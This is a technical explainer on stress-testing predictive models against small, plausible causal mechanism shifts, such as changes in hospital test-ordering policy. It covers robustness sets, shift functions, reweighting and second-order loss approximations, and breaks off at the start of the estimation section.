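# Stress-testing models with small causal shifts: finding plausible changes in mechanisms that sharply reduce performance

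## The question the test answers

Stress-testing a predictive model with small causal shifts means searching, before anyone relies on the model, for the small, plausible change in the process behind its data that would most worsen its predictions. The tester keeps the model fixed, varies the process, and uses existing data to estimate how much worse the model would do. The tester then reports both the drop in performance and the change that causes it. Medicine is the usual example, because hospital records reflect clinicians' decisions as well as patients' conditions.

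Suppose a model uses a patient's age, whether a doctor ordered a certain laboratory test, and any result from that test to estimate whether the patient has a disease. This is the running example in *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (Thams, Oberst and Sontag, 2022). Doctors order the test more often when they already suspect the disease, so the order itself is evidence of disease, even before a result comes back. Using this evidence lowers the model's error at the hospital that supplied the records, so training pushes the model to use it.

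The fact that a clinician ordered a test can itself help predict a patient's outcome. *Biases in electronic health record data* (Agniel, Kohane and Weber, 2018) examined 272 common laboratory tests in the records of 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. For 233 of those tests, the presence of an order was significantly associated with three-year survival, whatever the result. The paper also compared the timing of orders with the results for 174 tests, and timing predicted survival better for 118 of them. Clinicians who suspect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, usually measure lactate in the blood. In the training data that *Diagnostic suspicion bias and machine learning* (Prasad, Aydemir and colleagues, 2023) drew from one emergency department, 51% of the patients without sepsis had no lactate measurement, compared with 1% of the patients with it. The paper also points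 to an earlier sepsis model whose developers had replaced every missing value with −9,999. This gave untested patients an impossibly low lactate level, and a low level is normally reassuring.

If the diagnostic model is used at a second hospital, with the same kinds of patients and the same disease, but clinicians there order the test less freely, more sick patients reach the model without an order. The model scores them like the patients at the first hospital whom nobody suspected of having the disease. Its predictions get worse even though nobody's health has changed. Differences like this are common. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (Jeanselme, Martin and colleagues, 2025) lists medical training, local practice, policy and insurance incentives among the reasons why hospitals and countries observe their patients differently.

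The model itself may help to change the process. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes an intensive-care model called BEACON, which partly relies on how recently clinicians ordered laboratory tests as a proxy for how worried they were. Its developers had anticipated the effect but did not detect it in offline development. Once the model was running, lactate testing was more frequent in the four hours after an alarm than in randomly chosen control periods (74% against 60%). The alarms may have prompted doctors to test, or doctors and the model may have detected the same deterioration at the same time.

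Some clinical models depend less heavily on clinicians' orders. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* evaluated version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model at four sites using the AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen sick patient above a randomly chosen healthy one. The AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, when the model was judged against the time clinicians recognised sepsis, as inferred from orders for antibiotics, lactate and cultures. The evidence in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* is more mixed. Counting only predictions made before the first lactate order cut the AUROC to 0.75 under one definition of sepsis, but raised the area under the precision-recall curve, another summary of performance. Using culture and antibiotic orders as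 the cutoff made little difference. Whether a change in ordering would hurt performance, and by how much, therefore needs to be tested for each model.

### Mechanisms, and what it means to change one

A *loss* is a number that measures how wrong a prediction is. The simplest loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so its average is the error rate. A *distribution shift* is a difference between the data used to train or evaluate a model and the data it receives in use.

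A *causal graph* is a diagram without cycles in which an arrow from A to B means that A is a direct cause of B. In the laboratory example, age (A) influences disease (Y), both influence whether a clinician orders the test (O), and the result (L) depends on the disease and on whether there was a test at all. Each variable's *mechanism* is its conditional distribution given its direct causes. Multiplying the mechanisms together gives the joint distribution, that is, the probability of every combination of values:

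$$P(A, Y, O, L) = P(A)\,P(Y \mid A)\,P(O \mid A, Y)\,P(L \mid O, Y)$$

This factorization lets the tester change one part of the process and leave the rest alone. For example, a new ordering policy changes P(O | A, Y), the rate at which clinicians test patients of each age and disease status, but doesn't change the age distribution, the rate of disease at each age, or the accuracy of the test. A change to one or more mechanisms that leaves all the others fixed is a *mechanism shift*.

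A new testing policy changes both the distribution of the model's inputs and the relation between inputs and outcome, as Thams and colleagues point out. A test order is an effect of the disease, but the model uses it as an input. When clinicians change their ordering habits, the mix of inputs changes and so does the chance that a patient with given inputs is sick, even though the disease arises exactly as before. The change therefore doesn't quite fit either of two better-known categories described by Jeanselme and colleagues. These are *covariate shift*, in which the distribution of inputs changes but their relation to the outcome holds, and *concept shift*, in which the relation changes but the distribution of inputs stays the same.

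Changing a mechanism is also different from setting a variable. Setting O to "ordered" would mean testing every patient regardless of age or symptoms, which cuts the arrows into O. Under a mechanism shift, clinicians still decide case by case, and sick patients may still get more tests than healthy ones, but the testing rates change. Setting the variable is the extreme case, where the new rate is 0% or 100% for everybody. *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria, 2021) describes shifts in a conditional distribution as policy interventions or process changes. This interpretation requires that the variables the tester conditions on account for any common causes of the changed variable and the things it affects.

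The choice of which factor to change matters a good deal. Subbaswamy and colleagues searched for the part of the data on which a real diagnostic model performed worst. When they let all the inputs shift together, the worst case had a very different age distribution from the original data. When they let only the decision to order tests shift, the age distribution stayed the same. A hospital may learn something about its patient mix from the first search, but that search does not isolate the effect of a testing policy.

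The same confusion can arise from how the joint distribution is factored. Thams and colleagues consider writing it as P(Y) P(O | Y) P(L, A | O, Y), which is a valid factorization, and changing only P(O | Y). If older patients get more tests, the tested group is older than the untested group. Testing more people while holding each group's age mix fixed then makes the whole population older in the calculation, which no ordering policy can do. The calculation still yields a worst-case loss, but the shift that produces it can't be interpreted as a change a hospital might make.

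### A small example

A toy version of the laboratory case illustrates most of what follows. Half the patients are sick. Clinicians test 26.9% of the healthy patients and 73.1% of the sick ones. These percentages are round numbers on the *log-odds* scale, which converts a probability p to log(p/(1−p)). On this scale, 50% becomes 0, 26.9% becomes −1 and 73.1% becomes +1.

The model is a single rule: predict "sick" if a clinician ordered the test, and "healthy" otherwise. It makes a mistake when a healthy patient gets tested or a sick patient does not. Since the two groups are equally large,

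$$\text{error} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(O = 1 \mid Y = 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(O = 0 \mid Y = 1)$$

and with the rates above this comes to 26.9%. The rates come from a simulation by Thams and colleagues, whose own model also uses the test result and is right 75% of the time. The bare rule is right 73.1% of the time, so ignoring the result costs very little here and makes the arithmetic much easier to follow.

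Different ordering policies do very different things to this rule:

| Ordering policy | Healthy patients tested | Sick patients tested | Error of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original hospital | 26.9% | 73.1% | 26.9% |
| Fewer tests for everyone | 12% | 50% | 31% |
| No tests | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| A test for every patient | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Tests for the healthy only | 100% | 0% | 100% |

At the hospital that tests less, a test order is stronger evidence of disease than before, since about 81% of tested patients are sick, up from 73%. The rule still makes more mistakes, because half the sick patients now go untested and it classifies all of them as healthy. Checking whether orders still predict disease at the new hospital would have wrongly suggested that the rule still worked well there.

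### The formal question

Write f for the model, X for its inputs, Y for the truth and ℓ for the loss. Let 𝒫 be the *robustness set*, meaning all the shifted distributions that the tester is prepared to call plausible, with the original distribution among them. The test computes

$$\sup_{P \in \mathcal{P}} \; \mathbb{E}_P\big[\ell(f(X), Y)\big]$$

Here E_P is the average over patients drawn from distribution P, and "sup" (supremum) is the smallest number that none of these averages exceeds. In practice, this is the highest expected loss that any distribution in the set can produce, called the *worst-case loss*.

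The tester keeps the model f fixed during the search, without retraining it for the new conditions, and need not be its developer. Subbaswamy and colleagues have a third-party reviewer in mind. The methods of Thams and colleagues need only the model's loss on each record and the variables that matter for the shift, so the tester can use them without access to the model.

The test uses only data from the original distribution. The tester has no records from the second hospital and may not know which hospital it will be. An alternative is to gather independent datasets and try the model on each. Subbaswamy and colleagues accept that this helps, but it is expensive and sometimes impossible. If the datasets differ in ways nobody can fully describe, the cause of a poor score on one is also unclear. Working from the original data avoids the expense but depends on assumptions about what could change.

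The test's result depends heavily on those assumptions, which are encoded in 𝒫. If the set contains every possible ordering policy, the worst case for the toy rule is the last row of the table, where clinicians test all the healthy patients and none of the sick. Thams and colleagues get the same absurd answer for their own model when they leave the shift unconstrained. An error of 100% under a policy that no hospital would adopt is no reason to reject a model. But a set that is too narrow can leave out the change that actually happens and make the model look safer than it is.

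This is one reason the tester has to report the damaging distribution along with the worst-case loss. A clinician told that error could rise to 50% needs to see the testing rates behind that figure to judge whether it is realistic. The loss alone also doesn't show which kind of mistake to expect, and a hospital would guard against different kinds in different ways. The toy rule errs half the time whether the hospital stops testing or tests everybody, but it misses every sick patient in the first case and raises a false alarm for every healthy one in the second.

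*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) addresses the related problem of testing a model that is already running. It starts from a shift that an operator has seen in the incoming data while the true outcomes are late or missing. The same visible shift can come from a change in the population or from a fault in the software that prepares the inputs, so the tester has to know which mechanism changed to reproduce the shift on older data with known outcomes. The pre-deployment test has no observed shift to explain, but it also has to distinguish between mechanisms to describe the shifts it searches over.

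### Where the idea came from

The worst-case formula comes from *distributionally robust optimization*, a branch of statistics and operations research in which researchers train models to do as well as possible on the worst distribution in a set. They usually defined the set by statistical distance from the training data, without reference to causes. Some let the entire joint distribution change, while others let only the distribution of the inputs change, an assumption that fails when testing policy changes.

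Researchers in causal inference instead looked for predictors that rely only on relations that stay the same when selected mechanisms change, however large the change. In the laboratory example, a predictor that uses age alone is unaffected by changes in testing policy, since neither the age distribution nor the rate of disease at each age depends on who gets a test. But it also gives up everything the test could contribute, which is a large loss if testing rates will change only slightly. Rothenhäusler and colleagues, and later Oberst and colleagues, therefore studied changes of limited size in causal models where every relation is linear.

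Between 2020 and 2022, several groups turned from training robust models to measuring the robustness of existing ones. Subbaswamy and colleagues measured robustness to changes in a chosen conditional distribution. They held selected characteristics of the population fixed and found the part of the data on which the model performed worst. The same year, Li, Namkoong and Xia published an evaluation method for shifts in the inputs alone. Thams and colleagues then described each shift by a short list of numbers attached to particular mechanisms, which extended the earlier work on bounded causal changes beyond linear models.

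## Describing a shift as a change in a causal mechanism

The worst-case formula needs a set of distributions to search, and a tester can't list every way in which clinicians might order tests. Thams and colleagues make the set manageable by attaching a short list of numbers to each distribution in it, the *shift parameter* δ. If P_δ is the distribution with parameter δ, and Δ is the collection of values the tester allows, the robustness set is

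$$\mathcal{P} = \{P_\delta : \delta \in \Delta\}, \qquad 0 \in \Delta, \qquad P_0 = P$$

The tester can then search over δ instead of over distributions, with δ = 0 representing the original hospital. To do this, the tester must first decide how each value of δ changes a mechanism.

### Building the shifted distribution

Let W be the variable whose mechanism changes and Z its direct causes. In the laboratory example W is the test order O, and Z is age and disease together. The construction starts by writing the mechanism as a *conditional exponential family*, a standard form that covers many common distributions:

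$$P(W \mid Z) = g(W)\,\exp\!\big(\eta(Z)^\top T(W) - h(\eta(Z))\big)$$

The causes affect W only through η(Z), the *natural parameter*. This multiplies T(W), the *sufficient statistic*, which is the feature of W that the causes make more or less likely. If both are lists of numbers, ⊤ means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The factor g(W) is a baseline weight for each value of W that does not depend on the causes, and h(η(Z)) makes the probabilities add up to 1.

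For a yes/no variable W, coded 1 and 0, T(W) is W, g(W) is 1 and h(η) is log(1 + e^η), so the probability of a "yes" is e^η/(1 + e^η). This is the formula for turning log-odds into a probability, so η(Z) is the log-odds of W. In the toy hospital, where age plays no part, η is −1 for healthy patients and +1 for sick ones.

Next the tester chooses a *shift function* s(Z; δ) and adds it to the natural parameter:

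$$\eta_\delta(Z) = \eta(Z) + s(Z; \delta), \qquad s(Z; 0) = 0 \text{ for every } Z$$

Replacing η with η_δ throughout the formula gives the new mechanism P_δ(W | Z), which Thams and colleagues call a *δ-perturbation* of the old one. The condition at δ = 0 ensures that the set includes the original distribution. They also require s to be twice differentiable in δ, because their approximation of the loss uses its slope and curvature.

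Finally, the tester multiplies the new mechanism by all the old ones:

$$P_\delta(A, Y, O, L) = P(A)\,P(Y \mid A)\,P_\delta(O \mid A, Y)\,P(L \mid O, Y)$$

The tester has to know which variables influence ordering, and usually has to estimate how they do so, but does not need to model the three unchanged factors, such as how the result depends on the disease. That relation is already present in the records and is the same before and after the shift, so it cancels in the ratio of the two distributions.

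This is especially useful when the data include something as complicated as a photograph. Thams and colleagues also tested a model that classifies gender from synthetic images of faces, by changing how often attributes such as baldness and eyeglasses occur in different groups. They needed the probabilities of the attributes but no formula for the pixels of a face with given attributes. As a result, the shifts can't change how a face with the same attributes looks in a photograph, for example because of a different camera, unless the tester records the camera as another variable.

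### Yes/no and categorical variables

Any yes/no mechanism can be written in this form. Even if clinicians order tests by a rule that depends irregularly on age and disease, the rule gives each kind of patient some probability of a test, and every probability has a log-odds if we allow infinite values for 0% and 100%. The choice of shift function does restrict the stress test, because it determines which new rules the search can reach.

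The simplest choice is s(Z; δ) = δ, which adds the same amount to everyone's log-odds and so multiplies everyone's odds of a test by e^δ. With δ = −1, the log-odds in the toy hospital fall from −1 to −2 for healthy patients and from +1 to 0 for sick ones. Clinicians then test 12% of the healthy patients and 50% of the sick ones, which is the policy of fewer tests for everyone in the earlier table. The drop is 15 percentage points for the healthy and 23 for the sick, but a sick patient's odds of a test remain about 7.4 times a healthy patient's. This shift describes clinicians who have become more reluctant to test but distinguish sick from healthy patients as well as before. No value of δ can produce the absurd policy of testing only the healthy.

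Researchers in causal inference use the same shift to ask how outcomes would change if a treatment became somewhat more or less common. Kennedy (2017), in *Nonparametric causal effects based on incremental propensity score interventions*, expresses the shift as a multiplier on the odds, so a value of 1, rather than 0, means no change. Multiplying the odds by 1.5 raises a 5% chance of treatment to 7.3%, a 25% chance to 33% and a 50% chance to 60%. Kennedy argues that such changes can be more realistic than treating everybody, for instance when physicians slightly reduce the intensity of treatment.

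A chance of exactly 0% or 100% stays the same whatever the value of δ. This helps Kennedy, because he can estimate the effect without knowing what would happen to patients who never receive the treatment. But it also limits a stress test, because if the original hospital never tests children, no value of δ describes a hospital that does.

A tester who thinks that the two groups might change differently can give each its own number:

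$$s(Y; \delta) = \delta_0\,(1 - Y) + \delta_1\,Y$$

Here δ₀ applies to healthy patients and δ₁ to sick ones. With δ₀ = 1 and δ₁ = −1, both groups have log-odds of 0, so clinicians test half of each. The shift has in effect deleted the arrow from disease to test order, so a test order carries no information about disease and the toy rule is wrong half the time.

Thams and colleagues also write this family as s(Y; δ) = δ₀ + δ₁Y, where δ₀ is a change for everyone and δ₁ is an extra change for the sick. In this form, the policy of testing half of each group has δ₀ = 1 and δ₁ = −2. Both forms can express the same policies, but the same limit on the size of δ allows different policies in each, so the tester has to choose the form before setting the limit.

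Another one-number shift multiplies the log-odds instead of adding to them. It sets s(Z; δ) = δ·η(Z), so the new log-odds are (1 + δ)η(Z). In the toy hospital, δ = −0.5 brings the testing rates to 38% for the healthy and 62% for the sick, while δ = +0.5 moves them apart to 18% and 82%. The overall testing rate stays at 50% in both cases, but the change in how sharply clinicians distinguish the two groups raises the toy rule's error to 38% in the first case and lowers it to 18% in the second. A tester who tried only the uniform shift would miss this kind of change.

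The most flexible choice has a separate number for each combination of the causes' values. If k yes/no variables influence W, that takes 2^k numbers, and the shifts can then turn any mechanism with probabilities strictly between 0 and 1 into any other. In the face study, baldness depends on age group and gender, so it gets four numbers. This flexibility makes the result harder to describe. *Incremental causal effects*, a 2021 review of Kennedy's approach, similarly notes that shifts more elaborate than a single multiplier define more nuanced effects but may be less straightforward to interpret. When a cause is continuous, such as age in years, no finite list of numbers covers every possible rule, so the tester has to choose a formula, such as one change below 65 and another above it, or a change that follows a curve.

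Variables with more than two categories work in much the same way, with one score per category. Suppose clinicians order no test for 50% of patients, a routine test for 30% and an urgent one for 20%. Adding 0.69, the logarithm of 2, to the score for "urgent" doubles its weight relative to the others. Rescaling the shares to total 100% gives 42%, 25% and 33%.

### Continuous variables

For a continuous variable, the standard form requires the tester to choose a family of distributions, such as the Gaussian (the bell curve) or the gamma distribution for positive quantities, and assume that W follows it for every combination of causes. The parameters can still depend on the causes in any way. If a hospital has a large maternity ward and a large geriatric ward, its patients' ages probably have two peaks, and a single bell curve would describe them badly.

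As a simplification, we can model age, A, as a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, where only the mean changes. Thams and colleagues use μ/σ as the natural parameter and A/σ as the sufficient statistic. Adding δ to the natural parameter gives (μ + σδ)/σ, so the mean rises by δ standard deviations. If the mean age is 50 and the standard deviation is 15, then δ = 0.2 describes a hospital whose patients are three years older on average.

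The choice is less obvious when the spread depends on the causes. A Gaussian with a changeable variance has two natural parameters, μ/σ² and −1/(2σ²), which act on W and W². Suppose that some measurement averages zero in two groups of patients, with variance 1 in one group and 0.001 in the other (numbers that Thams and colleagues use). Three ways of shifting the mean, all with δ = 1, give very different results:

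| Amount added to the mean | Amount added to μ/σ² | New mean, variance 1 | New mean, variance 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ | δ/σ² | 1 | 1 (32 standard deviations) |
| δσ² | δ | 1 | 0.001 (0.03 standard deviations) |
| δσ | δ/σ | 1 | 0.032 (1 standard deviation) |

The first row moves both groups by the same amount, which Thams and colleagues consider unrealistic for the group with little spread. They suggest the variance-scaled shift in the second row as an alternative. It is the simplest mathematically, since it adds δ to the first natural parameter, and it makes some of the later estimation easier. But it can overcorrect, and in this example it hardly moves the narrow group, even relative to that group's own spread. The third row applies the age example to each group separately, moving each by one of its own standard deviations. The right row depends on what the tester thinks might happen.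 For example, the first row would be realistic if a wrongly calibrated instrument could add the same amount to everybody's reading.

A change to the variance has to keep the parameter −1/(2σ²) below zero, because a variance can't be negative. Multiplying this parameter by (1 + δ), with δ greater than −1, keeps it negative and divides the variance by (1 + δ), so δ = −0.5 doubles the variance. The mean depends on both natural parameters, so the tester also has to multiply μ/σ² by (1 + δ) to keep the mean unchanged.

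### Changing several mechanisms at once

A second hospital may have older patients as well as a different testing policy. The tester can give each changing mechanism its own shift function and join their parameters into one long δ:

$$P_\delta(A, Y, O, L) = P_{\delta_A}(A)\,P(Y \mid A)\,P_{\delta_O}(O \mid A, Y)\,P(L \mid O, Y)$$

Keeping a mechanism fixed doesn't keep its variable's overall distribution fixed. In one of the simulations by Thams and colleagues, the log-odds of disease and of testing both rise with age. If the mean age goes up by one standard deviation, the risk of disease for a patient of average age rises from 27% to 32%, although the risk at any given age is unchanged. The chance that a sick patient of average age is tested rises from 73% to 78%, with no change in testing policy. If clinicians also become more reluctant to test, lowering the log-odds of testing by 1 for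 every patient, that chance drops to 56%. Multiplying the mechanisms together accounts for these effects automatically.

The number of parameters can grow quickly. The face study shifts the mechanisms of eight attributes, with a separate parameter for each combination of values that an attribute's causes can take. Age group has no causes in the graph and needs one parameter, while narrow eyes depends on age group, gender and smiling and needs eight. The eight attributes need 31 parameters in total. Gender keeps its original distribution because it is the label the classifier predicts.

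There is some reason to expect real shifts to involve few mechanisms. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello et al., 2021) proposes the *sparse mechanism shift* hypothesis, that small changes in a distribution usually affect only some of its causal mechanisms. There may be exceptions. For example, a hospital that loses part of its budget might cut tests, staff and beds together. The construction allows for such a case, but only if the tester thinks to include every affected mechanism.

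In *Discrete Causal Representations from Heterogeneous Domains*, Garg, Stettler and colleagues (2026) use the same kind of shift to explain differences between existing datasets. They analyse World Values Survey answers from different countries. Their model treats people's underlying values as unobserved causes of their answers, and describes differences between countries as additive shifts on the log-odds scale in the mechanisms behind those values. They can estimate these shifts because they have data from each country, whereas a stress test has data from only one place and has to search over hypothetical shifts.

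### Adding an arrow to the graph

A new policy can make clinicians respond to something they previously ignored. Suppose clinicians at the original hospital order tests according to disease alone, as in the toy example, and another hospital tests patients over 65 more freely. The second hospital's causal graph has an arrow from age to test order that the original graph lacks.

The construction needs almost no change to handle this. At the original hospital, testing does not depend on age once the disease is known, so P(O | A, Y) equals P(O | Y). The tester can therefore include age among the causes from the start, with a log-odds η that does not vary with age. The shift function then adds δ for patients over 65 and nothing for anyone else, so the new arrow has no effect when δ = 0. With δ = 2, clinicians test 73% of the older healthy patients instead of 27%, and 95% of the older sick patients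 instead of 73%.

The new cause must not be a direct or indirect effect of the variable whose mechanism changes. For example, an arrow from the test result to the test order would create a cycle, because the order already influences the result. The product of the mechanisms would then no longer be a probability distribution.

For example, suppose that among patients with the same disease status, half of those tested get a positive result, and nobody gets one without a test. Suppose also that clinicians order the test for everyone with a positive result and for 30% of everyone else. Multiplying the probabilities from the two mechanisms gives 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 for a test with a positive result, 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 for a test without one, 0 for a positive result without a test, and 1 × 0.7 = 0.7 for neither. These add up to 1.35, so they can't be the probabilities of the four outcomes.

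Doctors order further tests based on earlier results. A tester can represent this by treating the first test order, its result and the second test order as three separate variables, with arrows that run forward in time.

### What goes wrong when a cause of testing is missing

The tester could also make a mistake that produces no such warning. The joint distribution equals P(Y) P(O | Y) P(L, A | O, Y) even when age influences testing. Because O is a yes/no variable, the tester can add δ to the log-odds of P(O | Y) and compute a worst-case loss as usual.

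This example of the calculation covers only a hospital's healthy patients, half of whom are older. Clinicians test 50% of the older patients and 20% of the younger ones, or 35% overall. A policy of testing more patients then multiplies each patient's odds of being tested by four, raising the rates to 80% and 50%, or 65% overall. The table compares this policy with a shift in P(O | Y) that produces the same overall rate.

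| Among healthy patients | Original hospital | Shift in P(O \| A, Y) | Shift in P(O \| Y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested | 35% | 65% | 65% |
| Older, among the tested | 71% | 62% | 71% |
| Older, among the untested | 38% | 29% | 38% |
| Older, among all | 50% | 50% | 60% |

Holding each group's age mix fixed again makes the healthy population older. It also changes how the disease rate varies with age. Suppose the hospital has as many sick patients as healthy ones, half of the sick are also older, and only the testing of healthy patients changes. Before the shift in P(O | Y), the disease rate is 50% at every age. Afterward it is 45.5% among older patients and 55.5% among younger ones, as if ordering more tests had altered who falls ill. A diagnostic model that uses age could then do better or worse for reasons unrelated to the testing policy, and someone stress-testing the model would wrongly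 attribute the difference to that policy.

Schölkopf and colleagues call a factorization like this one *entangled*. Their example is the altitude and average temperature of weather stations. Altitude influences temperature in much the same way in Austria and Switzerland, but the two countries have stations at different altitudes. In the causal factorization, P(altitude) P(temperature | altitude), only the first factor differs much between the countries, whereas both factors differ in the reverse factorization. Similarly, in the hospital example, the real policy lowers the share of older patients among those tested from 71% to 62%, so in the entangled factorization it changes P(L, A | O, Y) as well as P(O | Y).

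Changing only one factor of an entangled factorization would take an unlikely coincidence. *Phenomenological Causality* (2022) illustrates this with a child who places a ball on a track, where the starting position determines the speed that a sensor measures further down. An older child may choose higher starting positions, or somebody may move the sensor, and either change can happen without the other. But changing the distribution of speeds while keeping the distribution of starting positions for each speed would require matching changes to the child's behaviour and the sensor. Similarly, to produce the last column of the table, a hospital would have to test more of its healthy patients and attract more older healthy people, in exactly the right proportion.

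Thams and colleagues still allow such shifts, for example when nobody knows the causal structure. The tester can estimate the loss under these shifts, but the worst-case loss may be higher or lower than it would be over real testing policies.

Leaving out age does no harm if clinicians ignore it when ordering tests for patients with the same disease status. The tested and untested patients then have the same age mix, so changing the sizes of the two groups doesn't change the population's age distribution. A change in testing policy can affect only the variables that testing influences, so one way to check a calculated shift is to see whether it changes the patients' ages. If it does, the shift includes a change to something other than the policy.

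## Estimating performance under a shift that has not been observed

Thams and colleagues give two ways to estimate the loss at a given δ from the original records. *Importance sampling* reweights the records so that they resemble the shifted distribution. A *second-order approximation* extrapolates from how the loss changes near δ = 0. Importance sampling works well for yes/no variables but can be very noisy for continuous ones. The approximation is usually steadier, but it can be badly wrong when the shift is large.

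### Reweighting the records

If the shifted distribution produces some kind of record twice as often as the original, importance sampling counts each such record twice. The weight is the *density ratio* w_δ(V) = P_δ(V)/P(V), where V is everything in the record, and

$$\mathbb{E}_\delta[\ell] = \sum_v P_\delta(v)\,\ell(v) = \sum_v P(v)\,w_\delta(v)\,\ell(v) = \mathbb{E}[w_\delta\,\ell]$$

For continuous variables, integrals replace the sums. The tester multiplies each record's loss by its weight and averages the results.

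The unchanged mechanisms cancel, which leaves P_δ(W | Z)/P(W | Z). For a yes/no variable, adding s to the log-odds η makes the probability of a "yes" e^(η+s)/(1 + e^(η+s)) and that of a "no" 1/(1 + e^(η+s)). Dividing these by the old probabilities gives

$$w_\delta = e^{s}\,\frac{1+e^{\eta}}{1+e^{\eta+s}} \;\text{ if } W=1, \qquad w_\delta = \frac{1+e^{\eta}}{1+e^{\eta+s}} \;\text{ if } W=0$$

For the toy hospital's policy of fewer tests for everyone (δ = −1), the calculation with 1,000 records looks like this:

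| Patients | Records | Weight | Weighted count | Rule's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy, tested | 134 | 0.44 | 60 | wrong |
| Healthy, untested | 366 | 1.20 | 440 | right |
| Sick, tested | 366 | 0.68 | 250 | right |
| Sick, untested | 134 | 1.86 | 250 | wrong |

The wrong predictions have a weighted count of 310, so the estimated error is 31%, which matches the direct calculation for this policy. The reweighting also leaves 500 healthy and 500 sick patients, as it should, because a testing policy doesn't change who is ill.

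Reweighting can't create records that never occur under the original distribution, but Thams and colleagues show that their shifts never require this. A shifted mechanism has the same baseline factor g(W) as the original, multiplied by an exponential, which is always positive. The two distributions therefore have the same *support*, meaning that any record possible under one is possible under the other. However, a possible record may still be too rare to appear in the tester's sample.

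If the log-odds of a yes/no variable change by s, each weight lies between e^(−|s|) and e^(|s|). For s = −1, that range is 0.37 to 2.72. But when several mechanisms change, their weights multiply. If eight yes/no mechanisms each shift by 1, a record's weight could approach e⁸, or nearly 3,000.

The weights have no such ceiling when the variable is continuous. If X is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and its mean moves to δ, the weight is exp(δX − δ²/2). With δ = 2, a record at the old mean gets a weight of 0.14, and a record three standard deviations above it gets a weight of 55. Only about one record in 740 is at least that far above the old mean, so an estimate from 1,000 records may depend heavily on whether the sample includes none, one or three such records.

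A common rule of thumb estimates the effective sample size after weighting as the number of records divided by the average squared weight. In the Gaussian example, the average squared weight is exp(δ²), so at δ = 2 a sample of 1,000 records is equivalent to about 18. In the toy hospital, lowering everyone's log-odds of being tested by 2 still leaves the equivalent of about 600.

### Slope and curvature at the original distribution

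The second-order approximation avoids weights by replacing the loss, as a function of δ, with a quadratic that has the same value, slope and curvature at δ = 0:

$$\mathbb{E}_\delta[\ell] \approx \mathbb{E}[\ell] + \delta^\top \mathrm{SG}^1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top \mathrm{SG}^2\,\delta$$

The *shift gradient* SG¹ contains the derivative of the loss with respect to each entry of δ, and the *shift Hessian* SG² is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. Thams and colleagues show that both are averages over the original distribution.

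The derivation is short for the simple shift s = δ when δ and T(W) are single numbers. The weight is then

$$w_\delta = \exp\big(\delta\,T(W) - h(\eta+\delta) + h(\eta)\big)$$

and its derivative with respect to δ is w_δ multiplied by T(W) − h′(η + δ). In any exponential family, h′ is the mean of T(W) for the given causes. For example, the derivative of log(1 + e^η) is e^η/(1 + e^η), the probability of a "yes". At δ = 0 every weight is 1, so if we write ε for T(W) − E[T(W) | Z], the slope is

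$$\mathrm{SG}^1 = \mathbb{E}[\ell\,\varepsilon] = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{cov}(\ell,\,T(W) \mid Z)\big]$$

The covariance is positive when the loss and T(W) tend to be high together among records with the same Z. So if the model does worse on tested patients than on untested patients of the same age and disease status, a small increase in testing will raise the loss. Comparing the two groups without matching could give the wrong answer, because they also differ in age and disease status.

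Differentiating again brings in h″, the variance of T(W) given Z:

$$\mathrm{SG}^2 = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell\,\big(\varepsilon^2 - \mathrm{var}(T(W)\mid Z)\big)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{cov}(\ell,\,\varepsilon^2 \mid Z)\big]$$

The curvature is positive when the loss is higher for records in which W is far from its expected value in either direction. For example, if the mean of patient age A shifts by δ standard deviations (σ), the slope is cov(ℓ, A)/σ and the curvature is cov(ℓ, (A − E[A])²)/σ². A model that does badly on both very young and very old patients may have a slope near zero but a large positive curvature.

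The toy rule's error also has a slope of zero under a uniform change in testing, because a small increase in testing adds as many errors among the healthy as it removes among the sick. Under a linear approximation, the rule would appear insensitive to the policy, even though its error rises whether testing increases or decreases.

### The general theorem

The full result covers several mechanisms, each with its own shift function. For mechanism i, let ε_i be T_i(W_i) minus its expected value given Z_i, and let D_i and D_i⁽²⁾ be the first and second derivatives of the shift function at δ = 0. The part of the gradient for mechanism i is

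$$\mathrm{SG}^1_i = \mathbb{E}\big[D_i^\top\,\mathrm{cov}(\ell,\,T_i(W_i) \mid Z_i)\big]$$

and the blocks of the Hessian are

$$\mathrm{SG}^2_{ii} = \mathbb{E}\big[D_i^\top\,\mathrm{cov}(\ell,\,\varepsilon_i\varepsilon_i^\top \mid Z_i)\,D_i\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\ell\;D_i^{(2)\top}\varepsilon_i\big]$$

$$\mathrm{SG}^2_{ij} = \mathrm{cov}\big(\ell,\;D_i^\top\varepsilon_i\,\varepsilon_j^\top D_j\big) \quad \text{for } i \neq j$$

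The blocks with i ≠ j describe interactions. If the model does especially badly on patients who are both older than expected and tested when they normally wouldn't be, then an older population and a freer testing policy together reduce performance by more than the sum of their separate effects.

Thams and colleagues print the term with D_i⁽²⁾ with a minus sign, but differentiating the shifted distribution gives a plus. This can be checked with a 0/1 variable that has no causes and equals 1 with probability p, using s = δ² and the variable itself as the loss. The expected loss rises as δ moves away from zero in either direction, so the curvature must be positive, and the plus sign gives the correct value of 2p(1 − p). The error doesn't affect their experiments, because every shift function they use is linear in δ and has a second derivative of zero, but it would matter for a curved shift function.

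### From the formulas to an estimate

To estimate these quantities, the tester fits two regressions for each mechanism that changes. One predicts T(W) from Z, such as the chance of a test order from age and disease status, and the other predicts the model's loss from Z. Subtracting the predictions from the actual values gives each record two residuals, \(\hat\varepsilon_T\) and \(\hat\varepsilon_\ell\). For the simple shift, with N records,

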